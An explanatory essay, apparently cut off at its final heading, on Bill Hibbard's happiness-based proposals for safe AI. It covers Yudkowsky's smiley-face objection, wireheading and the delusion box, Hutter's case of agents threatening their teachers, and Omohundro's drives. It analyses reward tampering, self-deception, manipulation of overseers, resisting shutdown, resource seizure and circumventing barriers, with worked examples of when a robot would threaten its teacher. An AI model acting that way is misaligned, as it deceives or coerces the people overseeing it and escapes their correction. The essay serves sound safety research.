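# Bill Hibbard's revision of his human-happiness proposal for safe AI, 2008 to 2014

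## What did the happiness proposal say in 2008?

Bill Hibbard is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on scientific visualization and machine intelligence. In 2001 he proposed making superintelligent machines safe by using human happiness as the reward from which they learn. Critics objected that such a machine would find ways to collect its reward that nobody wanted. Between 2008 and 2014 Hibbard replaced the proposal with a series of mathematical designs in which the goal refers to a model of the world that the machine learns for itself. He wanted the machine to gain nothing by deceiving itself or by altering the people it serves. He last set out the original proposal in full in a journal paper in January 2008.

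Hibbard's proposal began as a column in *Computer Graphics*, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), which condensed a draft of his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002). He expected machines more intelligent than people within about a hundred years. He rejected the best-known scheme for controlling them, Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted designers to shape the machine's motives instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into more complex machines as an innate emotion, so that people's happiness would encourage a behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would have no values that served its own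 interests.

### Agents, histories and values

The 2008 paper contains no equations. Hibbard took up a standard mathematical framework a few years later, and its vocabulary makes the older proposal easier to examine. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an agent (a computer system, a person, an animal, even a plant) that deals with an environment in separate time steps. At step t the agent sends an action aₜ to the environment and receives an observation oₜ. A self-driving car's action might be to drive down a certain street, and its observation might be a diner on the right. The interaction history h is the sequence of everything that has passed between agent and environment so far:

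h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

ha is that history followed by one more action, and hao is that history followed by the action and the next observation.

To choose well, the agent must predict the results of its actions. It does this with an environment model, a program it infers from its history to explain and predict its observations. The agent uses the model to compute ρ(o | ha), the probability that it will observe o if it takes action a after history h. The model is probabilistic because the agent sees only part of its environment and because some physical events are uncertain to any observer.

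A utility function, u, gives each possible course of events a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. The agent has access to events only through its own actions and observations, so the most general utility function takes a history of these, h, as its input and gives a number, u(h), between 0 and 1. The reward used in reinforcement learning is a special case. Each observation includes a numerical reward, and the agent learns to increase the reward it receives over time. In this case u(h) is the latest reward, as Hibbard (2012) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

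The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future utilities count. Each step of delay multiplies a utility by γ. A utility of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.001 today if γ is 0.5, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99.

Two equations join these pieces:

v(h) = u(h) + γ max v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The maximum is over the actions open to the agent, and the sum is over the observations it might receive. The value of a history is its utility now plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches like a chess player's look-ahead, alternating between the agent's moves and the environment's. The agent then takes the action with the largest v(ha).

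Hibbard illustrates the averaging with a police robot that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. He assigns values to nine outcomes, from 0 if both people are shot dead to 1 if neither is shot, and gives the probability of each outcome if the robot fires and if it holds back. The average value is 0.764 for firing at the hitman and 0.36 for holding back, so the robot fires. The designer supplied the values, but the probabilities have to come from experience, through the model. An error in the values or the probabilities could reverse the decision.

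AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, is the extreme case of this scheme. It predicts using every program that fits its history, giving more weight to shorter programs. Hutter proved that AIXI maximises the expected value of its future, but no computer can carry out the calculation.

### A contract for superior minds

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) approached safe AI through the social contract, by which Hibbard meant the laws, morals and conventions under which people live together. He argued that this contract rests on the rarely questioned assumptions that people have roughly the same intelligence, share a set of motives, and live for a limited and roughly equal time. Machines more intelligent than people and people with enhanced brains would both break these assumptions.

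Hibbard measured the coming gap between human and machine intelligence by how many people each could know well. A human can know about 200, whereas a large server might know billions and could predict and influence politics and economics person by person. A corporation might make profit such a mind's only value, and a government might make political or military power its only value. Society would then face great intelligence with no compassion, which the existing social contract does not provide for.

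Hibbard described brains as reinforcement learners with four parts:

1. reinforcement values, which are the basic motives of behaviour;
2. algorithms that learn behaviours from those values;
3. a simulation model of the world, which the learner builds from its own interactions and which improves because accurate prediction is itself a reinforcement value;
4. a discount rate, which balances future rewards against current ones.

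In the later notation, the reinforcement values correspond to u, the simulation model to the environment model behind ρ, and the discount rate to γ. The learning algorithms find the good actions, a step the later notation writes as "max" without specifying how it is done. Hibbard admitted that nobody yet knew how to build algorithms or models adequate for intelligence. But people could debate the reinforcement values and the discount rate before any such machine existed, and most of his safety proposal concerns these two.

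This is also why Hibbard thought he could answer Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who had written that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that designers choose the motives of these minds and can build minds that do not want to get around the measures. Safety then depends entirely on the choice of values. If the values are slightly wrong, the machine has both the motive and the intelligence to act on them.

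In 2001, Hibbard had allowed predicted health and wealth as values alongside predicted happiness. By 2008 he had set aside any complex formula for well-being. He argued that letting each person express their own well-being is the measure that best respects human freedom. Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* introduced this idea and compared it to democracy, which trusts people to judge their own interests.

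He also made the measure more exact by having the machine attend to expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than short-term euphoria. Hibbard (2005) had explained why in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, citing Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people find happiness through a purpose outside their own pleasure and not by striving for immediate pleasure. The change improved the target but made it harder to observe. A machine can detect a smile with a camera, but to measure life satisfaction it has to rely on what people report or infer it from years of evidence.

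Hibbard wrote that in exchange for intelligence significantly above the human norm, "a mind must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds." This condition applies to enhanced people as well as machines. He had suggested the condition for people in 2001, when he imagined them moving into machine brains and gradually unlearning their selfishness under the pressure of a hard-wired love for everyone. *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, an undated abstract by Hibbard, states that people may augment their minds only if they let their values be changed. Hibbard conceded there that raising a person's intelligence will probably be much easier than changing that person's values, so the higher intelligence may well come first.

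The word "other" keeps the 2001 rule that a superior mind must have no values in its own interest. The phrase "intelligent minds" is new, as the earlier versions referred to humans. Hibbard wanted democratic governments to enforce the bargain by regulating development. This was a middle course between complete freedom to experiment and a ban, which he thought politically impossible.

### Five safeguards

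Hibbard called the engineering details "tricky", and the paper contains five rules for particular ways a machine could satisfy the bargain badly.

The first concerns how a machine that values people's satisfaction can tell who is a person and what a person's expressions mean. In the 2001 design, the machine's makers trained a recogniser once and then froze it. Hibbard dropped the freezing in his 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, because a fixed recogniser grows less reliable as the world changes, especially when the machines themselves are changing it. He proposed two sets of learning processes that run together. The recognising processes learn to identify humans and their happiness, and their reward is agreement from the people they currently recognise. The acting processes learn how to behave, and their reward is human happiness as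 the recognising processes define it at the time.

In 2008 Hibbard still wanted the machine to relearn continually, judged by its agreement with the general human consensus. His reason was that people would soon be modifying their bodies and brains, and a machine with an outdated idea of a human being might stop counting some of them. In 2005 he had also used relearning to answer the objection, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that machines of this kind would mass-produce smiling figures. The arrangement is circular because the machine's recogniser determines who counts as human, and those same humans grade the recogniser. A group left out at the start would have no say in its own exclusion, and Hibbard described no outside check.

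The extra weight on unhappiness deals with a different problem, which is how to combine the satisfaction of many minds into the one number that reinforcement learning works on at a time. In 2001 Hibbard had warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. By 2008 he accepted combining everybody's happiness into a single reinforcement value. As a safeguard, he argued that unhappiness should count for more than happiness, so that the machine works for those who need help, as parents give most attention to the child who needs it most. He expected the same rule to prevent a tyranny of the majority, in which most people want a few to be oppressed.

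Giving a fixed extra weight to the victim's loss means that oppression must benefit more people before the machine supports it, but does not rule it out. Suppose that oppressing one person raises the satisfaction of nine others by one unit each and lowers the victim's by five. With equal weights, the total rises by four, and the machine sides with the majority. If the victim's loss counts triple, the total falls by six, and the machine refuses. But with sixteen beneficiaries, the total rises by one, and the machine sides with the majority again.

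Only a rule that puts the worst-off person ahead of everyone else would rule it out. Hibbard had proposed such a rule in 2005, under which a machine should maximise the happiness of the least happy. He took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people ignorant of their own place in society would want to do the most for those worst off. Hibbard recognised that someone inconsolably unhappy could take up the machine's whole effort while everyone else went without. The 2008 weighting avoids this problem if the weight is not too large, but it gives up the guarantee that the 2005 rule provided.

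Hibbard meant the emphasis on the long term to stop the machine from pandering, or supplying pleasures now that bring unhappiness later. His example in the undated abstract was drug use. Suppose one course of action gives a person a satisfaction of 1 now and 0.2 at each of the next ten steps, as a drug might, and another gives 0.6 throughout. With γ at 0.3, the machine chooses the drug, by 1.09 to 0.86. With γ at 0.9, it chooses the steadier life, by 4.12 to 2.17. The remedy works, but it makes the machine's choice depend more on its predictions, because most of the value now lies in future years. Hibbard welcomed this in 2004, saying that heavy weighting of the long term would lead the machine to use its simulation model to study what makes people happy over time.

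The machine needs accurate prediction as a second value, or it has no reason to improve its simulation model. Because more computing power usually improves predictions, the machine might take resources that people need. In *Emotions Versus Laws*, Hibbard had thought this would not be a problem, because a machine would want better simulations only to serve people better, and an interest derived from human interests would be safe. By 2005 he no longer relied on that argument, and the 2008 paper includes an explicit rule that a superintelligent mind should increase its computing resources only when its simulation model predicts that the gain in accuracy will bring a net increase in the happiness of others.

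This rule anticipates what Hibbard later called unintended instrumental actions, which are harmful steps, such as seizing resources, that an agent takes to achieve its stated goal. But the rule covers only computing resources, not money, land or political influence. It also relies on a forecast from the same model that the machine is trying to improve, and the word "net" allows some people to lose if others gain more.

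The last rule sets how the dead are counted. A machine designed to reduce unhappiness can do so by helping unhappy people or by causing their deaths, and Hibbard had noticed in 2001 that maximising average happiness might reward killing them. If three people have satisfaction scores of 8, 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average is 6. If the third person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8. In 2008 Hibbard proposed that the dead still be counted, at the most unhappy value, here 0, which lowers the average to about 5.3. Death then always lowers the score, even the death of someone whose misery can't be relieved.

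The rule does prevent that, but it allows no exceptions. A machine that follows it can never count death as a relief, whatever the dying person wants, and Hibbard acknowledged in 2005 that euthanasia is a matter of political debate. The rule also works badly with the Rawlsian rule of the same year. If the dead count as the least happy people, and nothing can make them happier, then a machine that serves only the least happy has no basis for choosing between actions. The weighted total of 2008 avoids this problem, because people already dead contribute an amount that no action can change.

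### A world model with no values defined over it

These rules require an AI that can pick people out of its sensory data, forecast their satisfaction decades ahead, and estimate what more computing power would do for them. Hibbard's AI does this with a simulation model that it learns through interaction. But he did not define a function that takes the state of that model and returns a number. He stated the values only in English, so the reader has to guess how they apply to the contents of the model.

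Hibbard's wording permits two readings. In the bargain he wrote of other minds' satisfaction itself, but where he introduced the measure he wrote of people's expressions of it. A machine that scores expressions adds up the reports, faces and voices that reach its senses, whereas a machine that scores satisfaction uses them as evidence to infer how each person's life is going, and values the inferred state. Someone miserable who insists that all is well would raise the first machine's score, but the second would infer the misery if its model were good. In symbols, u could depend only on the observations in h, or it could depend on the state of the model that the agent has inferred from h.

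*Model-based Utility Functions* cites the 2008 paper as an earlier example of utility functions for agents that learn their environment models, because the machines it describes learn, and constantly relearn, to recognise humans and their emotions. The claim is fair as far as recognition goes, since a learned category of humans, with emotions attached to its members, is a structure inside a learned model. But a machine that recognises people's emotions could maximise either version of u, and nothing in the 2008 paper settles which.

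## Was the smiley-face objection sound?

A machine that scores people's expressions rather than their satisfaction can raise its score by producing expressions that don't belong to any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this objection to Hibbard in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy Hibbard's values, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

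Hibbard (2003) answered that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like this. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and would come to equate human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work in its model of the world. He compared such a mind to a baby, who first loves its mother for touch, warmth and milk and later connects those simple values to a detailed model of her. The comparison assumes that a machine's values would develop as a baby's do, which is the point in dispute. A baby's values may develop this way because of how human brains work, and Hibbard described no mechanism that would produce the same result in a machine.

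Yudkowsky (2008) published the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he had posted in draft on 4 June 2006. He distinguished philosophical failure, in which designers build the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which they misunderstand how their code works. He gave Hibbard's 2001 proposal and a story about the US Army as examples of technical failure.

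Yudkowsky told the tank story in full in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post. In the story, researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted 100 new photographs without an error, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky never found the source of the story and warned that it might not be true. His argument requires only that one set of examples can fit several rules, and that success on similar examples does not show which rule the network has learned.

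The training examples in Hibbard's design are smiling people. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so its trainers never get a chance to correct it for getting them in stranger ways. A machine that could build with single molecules would have other ways to produce whatever its recogniser scores as a smile. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would then "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

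### The exchange of June 2006

Hibbard (2006) replied the day after the draft appeared. He objected that he had never proposed neural networks like the army's. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smileys would certainly not fool it. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea that Hibbard had replaced in 2004 with recognisers that keep learning.

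Yudkowsky (2006) answered on 6 June that the army's network was only an illustration. He argued that the same problem can arise whenever a program learns from examples by searching among possible rules, and that Hibbard had not shown an algorithm that avoids it. Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a superintelligence would notice the mistake. In his view, the machine is its code, so it doesn't get to inspect the code and return it if the results look wrong. By the time it could make molecular smileys, correction would come too late, because people's frowns would be outweighed by so many smiling shapes. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs.

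On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to choose between two claims: that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but never friendliness. Hibbard thought that the army's network was simply a failure of intelligence, and that the smiley story gave a brilliant machine an absurdly stupid recogniser. He repudiated hard-wired recognition, the part of the 2001 paper that Yudkowsky had quoted, but kept reinforcement learning, with collective long-term happiness as the basic value.

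He also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the proposal. This version included continual relearning, extra weight on unhappiness and a rule for counting the dead, all of which also appear in the 2008 paper. The machine would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human does. It would combine people's happiness using a method, such as averaging, that gives it no incentive to change the number of people. It would also have models of what makes each person happy in the long term and of how people affect one another.

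Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, answered the challenge by arguing that a machine that had found people's pleasure centres could simply leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine wouldn't either. He asked why it would do something that Powell could clearly see people would not want. Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want", whereas the machine cared only about making them happy. Hibbard responded that people's words, and the whole way they live, are among the expressions that the machine would value, so he was now defending a much richer target than smiles.

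In his fullest answer, on 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their 1s and 0s. Sorting them into the categories a designer wants is a different task, because the boundary between the categories is not in the pictures. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked positive, and an assortment of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked negative. Later the machine has to classify new smiles, galaxies, tiny factories and smileys. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits the training examples perfectly, but so does a rule that also accepts smileys, and Yudkowsky wrote that "you cannot throw computing power at this problem."

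*Magical Categories* considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. With only four pixels, there are 16 possible images and 65,536 ways to sort them into two groups. If a trainer labels ten of those 16 images, 64 ways of sorting still fit every label. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others, determines which one it learns. A faster learner with the same bias arrives at the same rule sooner.

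Hibbard closed the exchange on 15 June by arguing that reinforcement learning is a problem that many kinds of algorithm can solve. He counted evolution and the scientific method as examples, and he believed that human brains also solve it, using algorithms nobody yet knows. He concluded that the failure of one kind of algorithm proves nothing about the others. He also argued that people must largely agree about categories because they can understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if agreement with them reinforces its learning. He admitted that he could not prove a machine would remain friendly, and claimed only that his design made this more likely.

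Hibbard was blunter in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a summary for his website. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish smileys from faces, but that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy and still couldn't tell them apart. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

### Knowing a goal and having it

The exchange mixes three claims: that training gives the machine the wrong signal, that the machine cannot know what its designers meant, and that it knows but has no reason to care. Hibbard answers some of these much better than others.

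Hibbard has the stronger argument on whether the machine could know what people mean by a smile. A machine able to take over a galaxy against human opposition would have to predict people well, which would require learning this. His charge of contradiction is fair against anyone who denies it. Yudkowsky mostly did not, although *Magical Categories* comes close when it describes the real problem as one of communication. Yudkowsky's example there is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody who labelled such pictures would have had to consider the question. This is true of the pictures, but a machine that could also read what people wrote about the case would have much more evidence.

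Knowing what people meant does not by itself change what the machine pursues. In Hibbard's later notation, that knowledge improves the predictions ρ, which makes the machine better at finding outcomes with a high u, but it does not change u. The machine can correctly predict that people would call a molecular smiley a fake and still give it a high score, so Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails here. The 2001 design was especially vulnerable to this problem because its makers fixed the values before the more intelligent machine existed.

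Richard Loosemore revived the charge in 2014, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He argued that people would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed to make humanity happy by keeping everyone in bottles of dopamine, so it is odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent. But this depends on what "intelligent" means. If it includes sharing human purposes, the machine does not qualify, though it could still be very good at carrying out the plan.

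Hibbard's only real answer on this point is his 2004 design, in which agreement with people reinforces the recogniser, so what the machine learns about human categories can change what it values. This depends on the agreement being genuine, but Yudkowsky had already replied on 12 June that tiny speakers chirping approval might serve as agreement just as smileys serve as smiles. The same problem of the machine learning the wrong signal therefore arises for approval as it did for happiness.

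Hibbard could answer the particular example of a wrong signal, because trainers who worry about smileys can show the recogniser thousands of them, marked negative. But they can do this only for cases they have thought of, and a machine searching for high scores will search the other cases too. A recogniser that is wrong about one possible scene in a million would judge everyday scenes very well, but a machine that chooses which scene to bring about will choose the misjudged one if it has the highest score. The problem remains even though reinforcement learning is a framework and not an algorithm, since every algorithm that generalises from examples has to prefer some rules to others. Yudkowsky had shown that the failure could happen in many ways, but not that it must happen or that smileys in particular would be the result.

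### Yudkowsky's later versions

In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky also considered a machine that agrees with Hibbard about which human facial expressions are smiles. He wrote that, once powerful enough, it would wire people's real faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Better recognition would not answer this version of the objection, because the machine already classifies everything correctly and the fault lies in choosing smiles as the target. Hibbard's move to long-term life satisfaction was a reasonable response to that fault.

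Yudkowsky returned to the example at a 2011 conference. The short published version of his paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, presents friendly AI as solvable but not by any simple design, and recommends starting with detailed learning from human values. In the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had still not abandoned his proposal. He traced the disagreement to the word "stupid", which people apply to outcomes that rank low in their own preferences, while a machine with other preferences would not consider a galaxy of smileys a blunder.

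Yudkowsky used the scenario again in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In it, designers show a learning algorithm happy, smiling people labelled as valuable. The early results look good, but the machine makes molecular smiley faces once it can. He argued that cognitive power alone does not prevent this. Hibbard had already called the argument moot in 2012.

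### Have better classifiers vindicated Hibbard?

Hibbard's forecast about recognition has held up well. Current AI models can tell a drawing of a smiley from a photograph of a smiling person, and can explain why a forced smile is poor evidence of happiness. After large language models appeared, people debated at length on a forum how much this counts in his favour.

His defenders note that in 2008 Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of teaching a machine goodness from labelled examples. He compared it to building a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. Programs that learn board games from the results of their own play now do something close to that. The strongest versions also search ahead through possible moves, but one of the networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used no search and still won 85% of its games against a strong conventional program.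 The defenders argue that if networks can learn such concepts from data, they may also learn to score predicted states of the world much as a person would. They also argue that if the difficulty was one of communication, as Yudkowsky wrote, progress in communication should count against his objection.

The other side replies that his main point was about what a machine would pursue, and that it is easier to build a machine that recognises a concept than one that can safely maximise it. For example, a language model can judge essays sensibly, yet the text it rates as most probable may be a single word repeated over and over. Human labels also include the labellers' mistakes, so the rule that best predicts them may be "looks happy to the person checking". A machine that maximised this would become skilled at deceiving the checker. And a system might come to understand human values well only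 after it had become too capable for anyone to change its goals.

The defenders have the better case on how hard human concepts are to learn, and *Magical Categories* seems too pessimistic about it. But even the most committed defenders did not expect Hibbard's 2001 plan to work as he stated it. A recogniser's good performance on the photographs and texts people give it does not establish what it would score highest among everything a superintelligence could build. Nor does a model's ability to describe happiness in words solve the technical problem of matching that description to the people in another machine's learned model of the world.

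## Why would a reward maximiser tamper with its reward?

The smiley-face objection concerns a machine with the wrong idea of happiness, but a machine with the right idea could also go wrong. A reinforcement learner maximises a number that some device or person has to produce and deliver. If the machine can influence that device or person, it may be able to get a high score more easily that way than by making people happy.

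In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner wired the reward centres of rats' brains to a lever that sent a current through them when the rats pressed it. Hibbard (2015) recounts in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that the rats preferred pressing the lever to eating. A rat's brain normally produces this reward when the rat does something useful, such as finding food, but the lever produced it without the food. The term "wireheading" comes from these experiments. The rats learned what the lever did by pressing it, but a machine that predicts the results of its actions could work out in advance that such a lever would increase its reward, and build one.

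### Teachers and batteries

Marcus Hutter discussed the problem for AIXI in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An earlier article, Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), contains the same argument. AIXI chooses the action with the largest expected value of

rₖ + … + rₘ

where rₖ is the reward it receives at step k and m is its last step. Nothing in this sum depends on how a reward came about. A point that a teacher awards for good work counts exactly as much as a point that a frightened teacher awards.

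Hutter concluded that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He did not consider this a defect of AIXI in particular, because anything more intelligent than humans could manipulate them.

Whether a threat earns a robot more reward than honest work depends on how people can respond. Suppose that honest work earns the robot one point at 70 of the next 100 steps, and that a threat would make its teacher award a point at all 100. If there is a 40 per cent chance that someone responds by switching the robot off at once, the threat earns 60 points on average, so the robot keeps working. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the threat earns 80 points on average, so the robot makes it. The robot's good behaviour depends on people's ability to stop it, and they would be less able to stop a more capable robot.

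Hutter was less worried about an agent that hacks directly into its own reward signal. He thought this might happen where there were no people to manipulate, but expected AIXI to resist because of the long-term consequences, much as most people avoid hard drugs. For example, a robot that neglects its battery stops working and gets no more reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) still answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would take drugs in this sense, but he now referred readers to a paper that argued otherwise. He also left open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly, or egoists, psychopaths or killers. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) went further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, reviewing the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, so that they could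 intervene in their own reward.

Hibbard came to this mathematics by studying how to measure the intelligence of an artificial agent, the subject of several papers he wrote between 2008 and 2011. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Hibbard studied the biases of this measure and adapted it to finite machines. In 2011 he proposed grading agents by the most difficult set of environments they could handle. In this work he described agents in terms of histories, environments and rewards, as Hutter did. His 2011 paper appeared in the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, along with two papers that changed his approach to safety, one by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau and the other by Daniel Dewey.

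### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They divided the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the real world, and a delusion box between that world and the agent's senses. One time step works as follows:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box.
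2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with a true observation.
3. The box runs the agent's program on the true observation.
4. The agent receives whatever the program puts out.

At first the box contains a program that changes nothing, so the agent sees the world as it is. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident in the box's existence as their argument requires. The box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

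They then compared four agents that choose actions by nearly the same equations Hibbard used, but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it would earn in a world with a box if it left the box alone. If the agent uses the box, it gets 1 at each step if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not, so using the box is worth at least P. If the agent does not use the box, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so this is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

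P > rP + (1 − P)

which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold falls from about 0.83 at r = 0.8 to about 0.56 at r = 0.2, because an agent that gets little reward from honest work has more to gain by tampering.

These thresholds are upper limits, because they are based on the assumption that an agent earns nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there and a perfect score if it doesn't try. But the agent sends its program for the box alongside an ordinary action, so it could keep working while it tries the box. If a failed attempt loses no reward and honest work earns r in either kind of world, the agent gains by trying at any P above zero.

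The goal-seeking agent scores 1 the first time its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that success. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten actions, but a single false observation would make it appear achieved, Ring and Orseau's bounds imply that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. The agent needs less confidence to use the box when the honest route is longer.

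The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes errors in the real world, which is complicated, but the box can supply a sequence that is trivial to predict. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will switch to this sequence once it considers the box more likely than not.

The reward-seeking agent can forge its reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world as it is.

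The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility rises as its history rules out more of the programs that could describe its environment. Because the agent itself wrote the program in the box, it learns nothing about the world outside from observations that program makes up. To learn more, it has to let true observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, and that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

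That recommendation was of little use to Hibbard, who needed an agent that served people and also had no reason to deceive itself. The recommended agent does not deceive itself, but its goal is unrelated to human welfare, and it might learn a great deal by experimenting on people.

### How much the argument establishes

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they could not rigorously prove each one. Hibbard also said the arguments were not complete proofs, but he took the problem of reward tampering seriously enough to redesign his agents to address it.

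The largest gap is the assumption about P. If the agent has never tried the box, its estimate of P may stay low, and by the inequality it then has no reason to start. Ring and Orseau show elsewhere in the paper that an ideal agent can permanently stop exploring. Their example is an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, in an environment that might delete the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it never discovers whether the danger has passed. A reward-seeking agent might avoid a delusion box in the same way if it had reason to think the first attempt would reduce its reward.

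The argument also concerns agents that plan. A simple learner that repeats whatever has earned reward would not use a box it had never tried, but a planner could use it because it predicts that doing so will bring reward. Better reasoning makes the problem worse if it makes that prediction more accurate. Ring and Orseau note that even Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not keep an agent away from the box. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement by its own utility function, which does not help if that function favours the box.

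If an agent plans to maximise a quantity it receives through its observations, and believes it can easily set that quantity directly, it will do so.

### Why a satisfied machine would not sit still

Ring and Orseau's second set of results suggests that an agent that has set its own reward to the maximum still has a reason to act on the world, so it isn't necessarily harmless. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In their simplest case, the code can be only the original program, which sets the box to put out a reward of 1, or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to put out zero. The agent gets full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best strategy is to protect its code. In this case it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

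This weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs. A person on hard drugs may lose the ability to look after themselves, but a machine that forges only its reward can still detect a low battery. It has a strong reason to recharge, because a flat battery would end its perfect scores. Ring and Orseau show the equivalence only for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect learning agents to behave similarly.

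Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had argued that self-protection does not require tampering. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, given that March and published as a transcript in 2009, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from doing that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play more or better chess, so it will try to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and the harmful actions they lead to are what Hibbard called unintended instrumental actions.

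Tampering and resource-seeking can reinforce each other. Once an agent has tampered with its reward so that it receives the maximum at every step, human happiness no longer affects that reward. The agent can then increase its expected total only by making the rewards last longer or making them more secure. Extra power supplies, spare computers and defences against anyone who might repair the agent would all help.

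Designers could try to block the agent's access to its reward hardware. Omohundro considered similar barriers against self-improvement and expected an intelligent system to treat them as problems to solve. If its designers forbade it to change its own code, it might build another machine to run the changed code. A reward maximiser's goal would likewise give it a reason to look for a way around a barrier protecting its reward signal.

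Omohundro thought that whether a system tampers with its reward depends on how its designers formulate the goal. A chess robot will have a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is the number in that register, it can run a small program to increase the number instead of playing chess, but if its utility function refers to games actually won, changing the register would not increase its utility. Omohundro therefore expected almost all advanced systems to protect their means of measuring utility from corruption.

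Omohundro's claim seems to contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents corrupt their means of measurement in three cases out of four. The two are consistent because they concern different kinds of goal. A machine with a goal about the world needs accurate measurements to make good decisions, whereas a machine whose goal is the measurement itself doesn't need it to be accurate. But Omohundro did not explain how to give a goal about the world to a machine that knows the world only through its observations. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the machine's learned model of the world.

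### Dewey's uncertain agent

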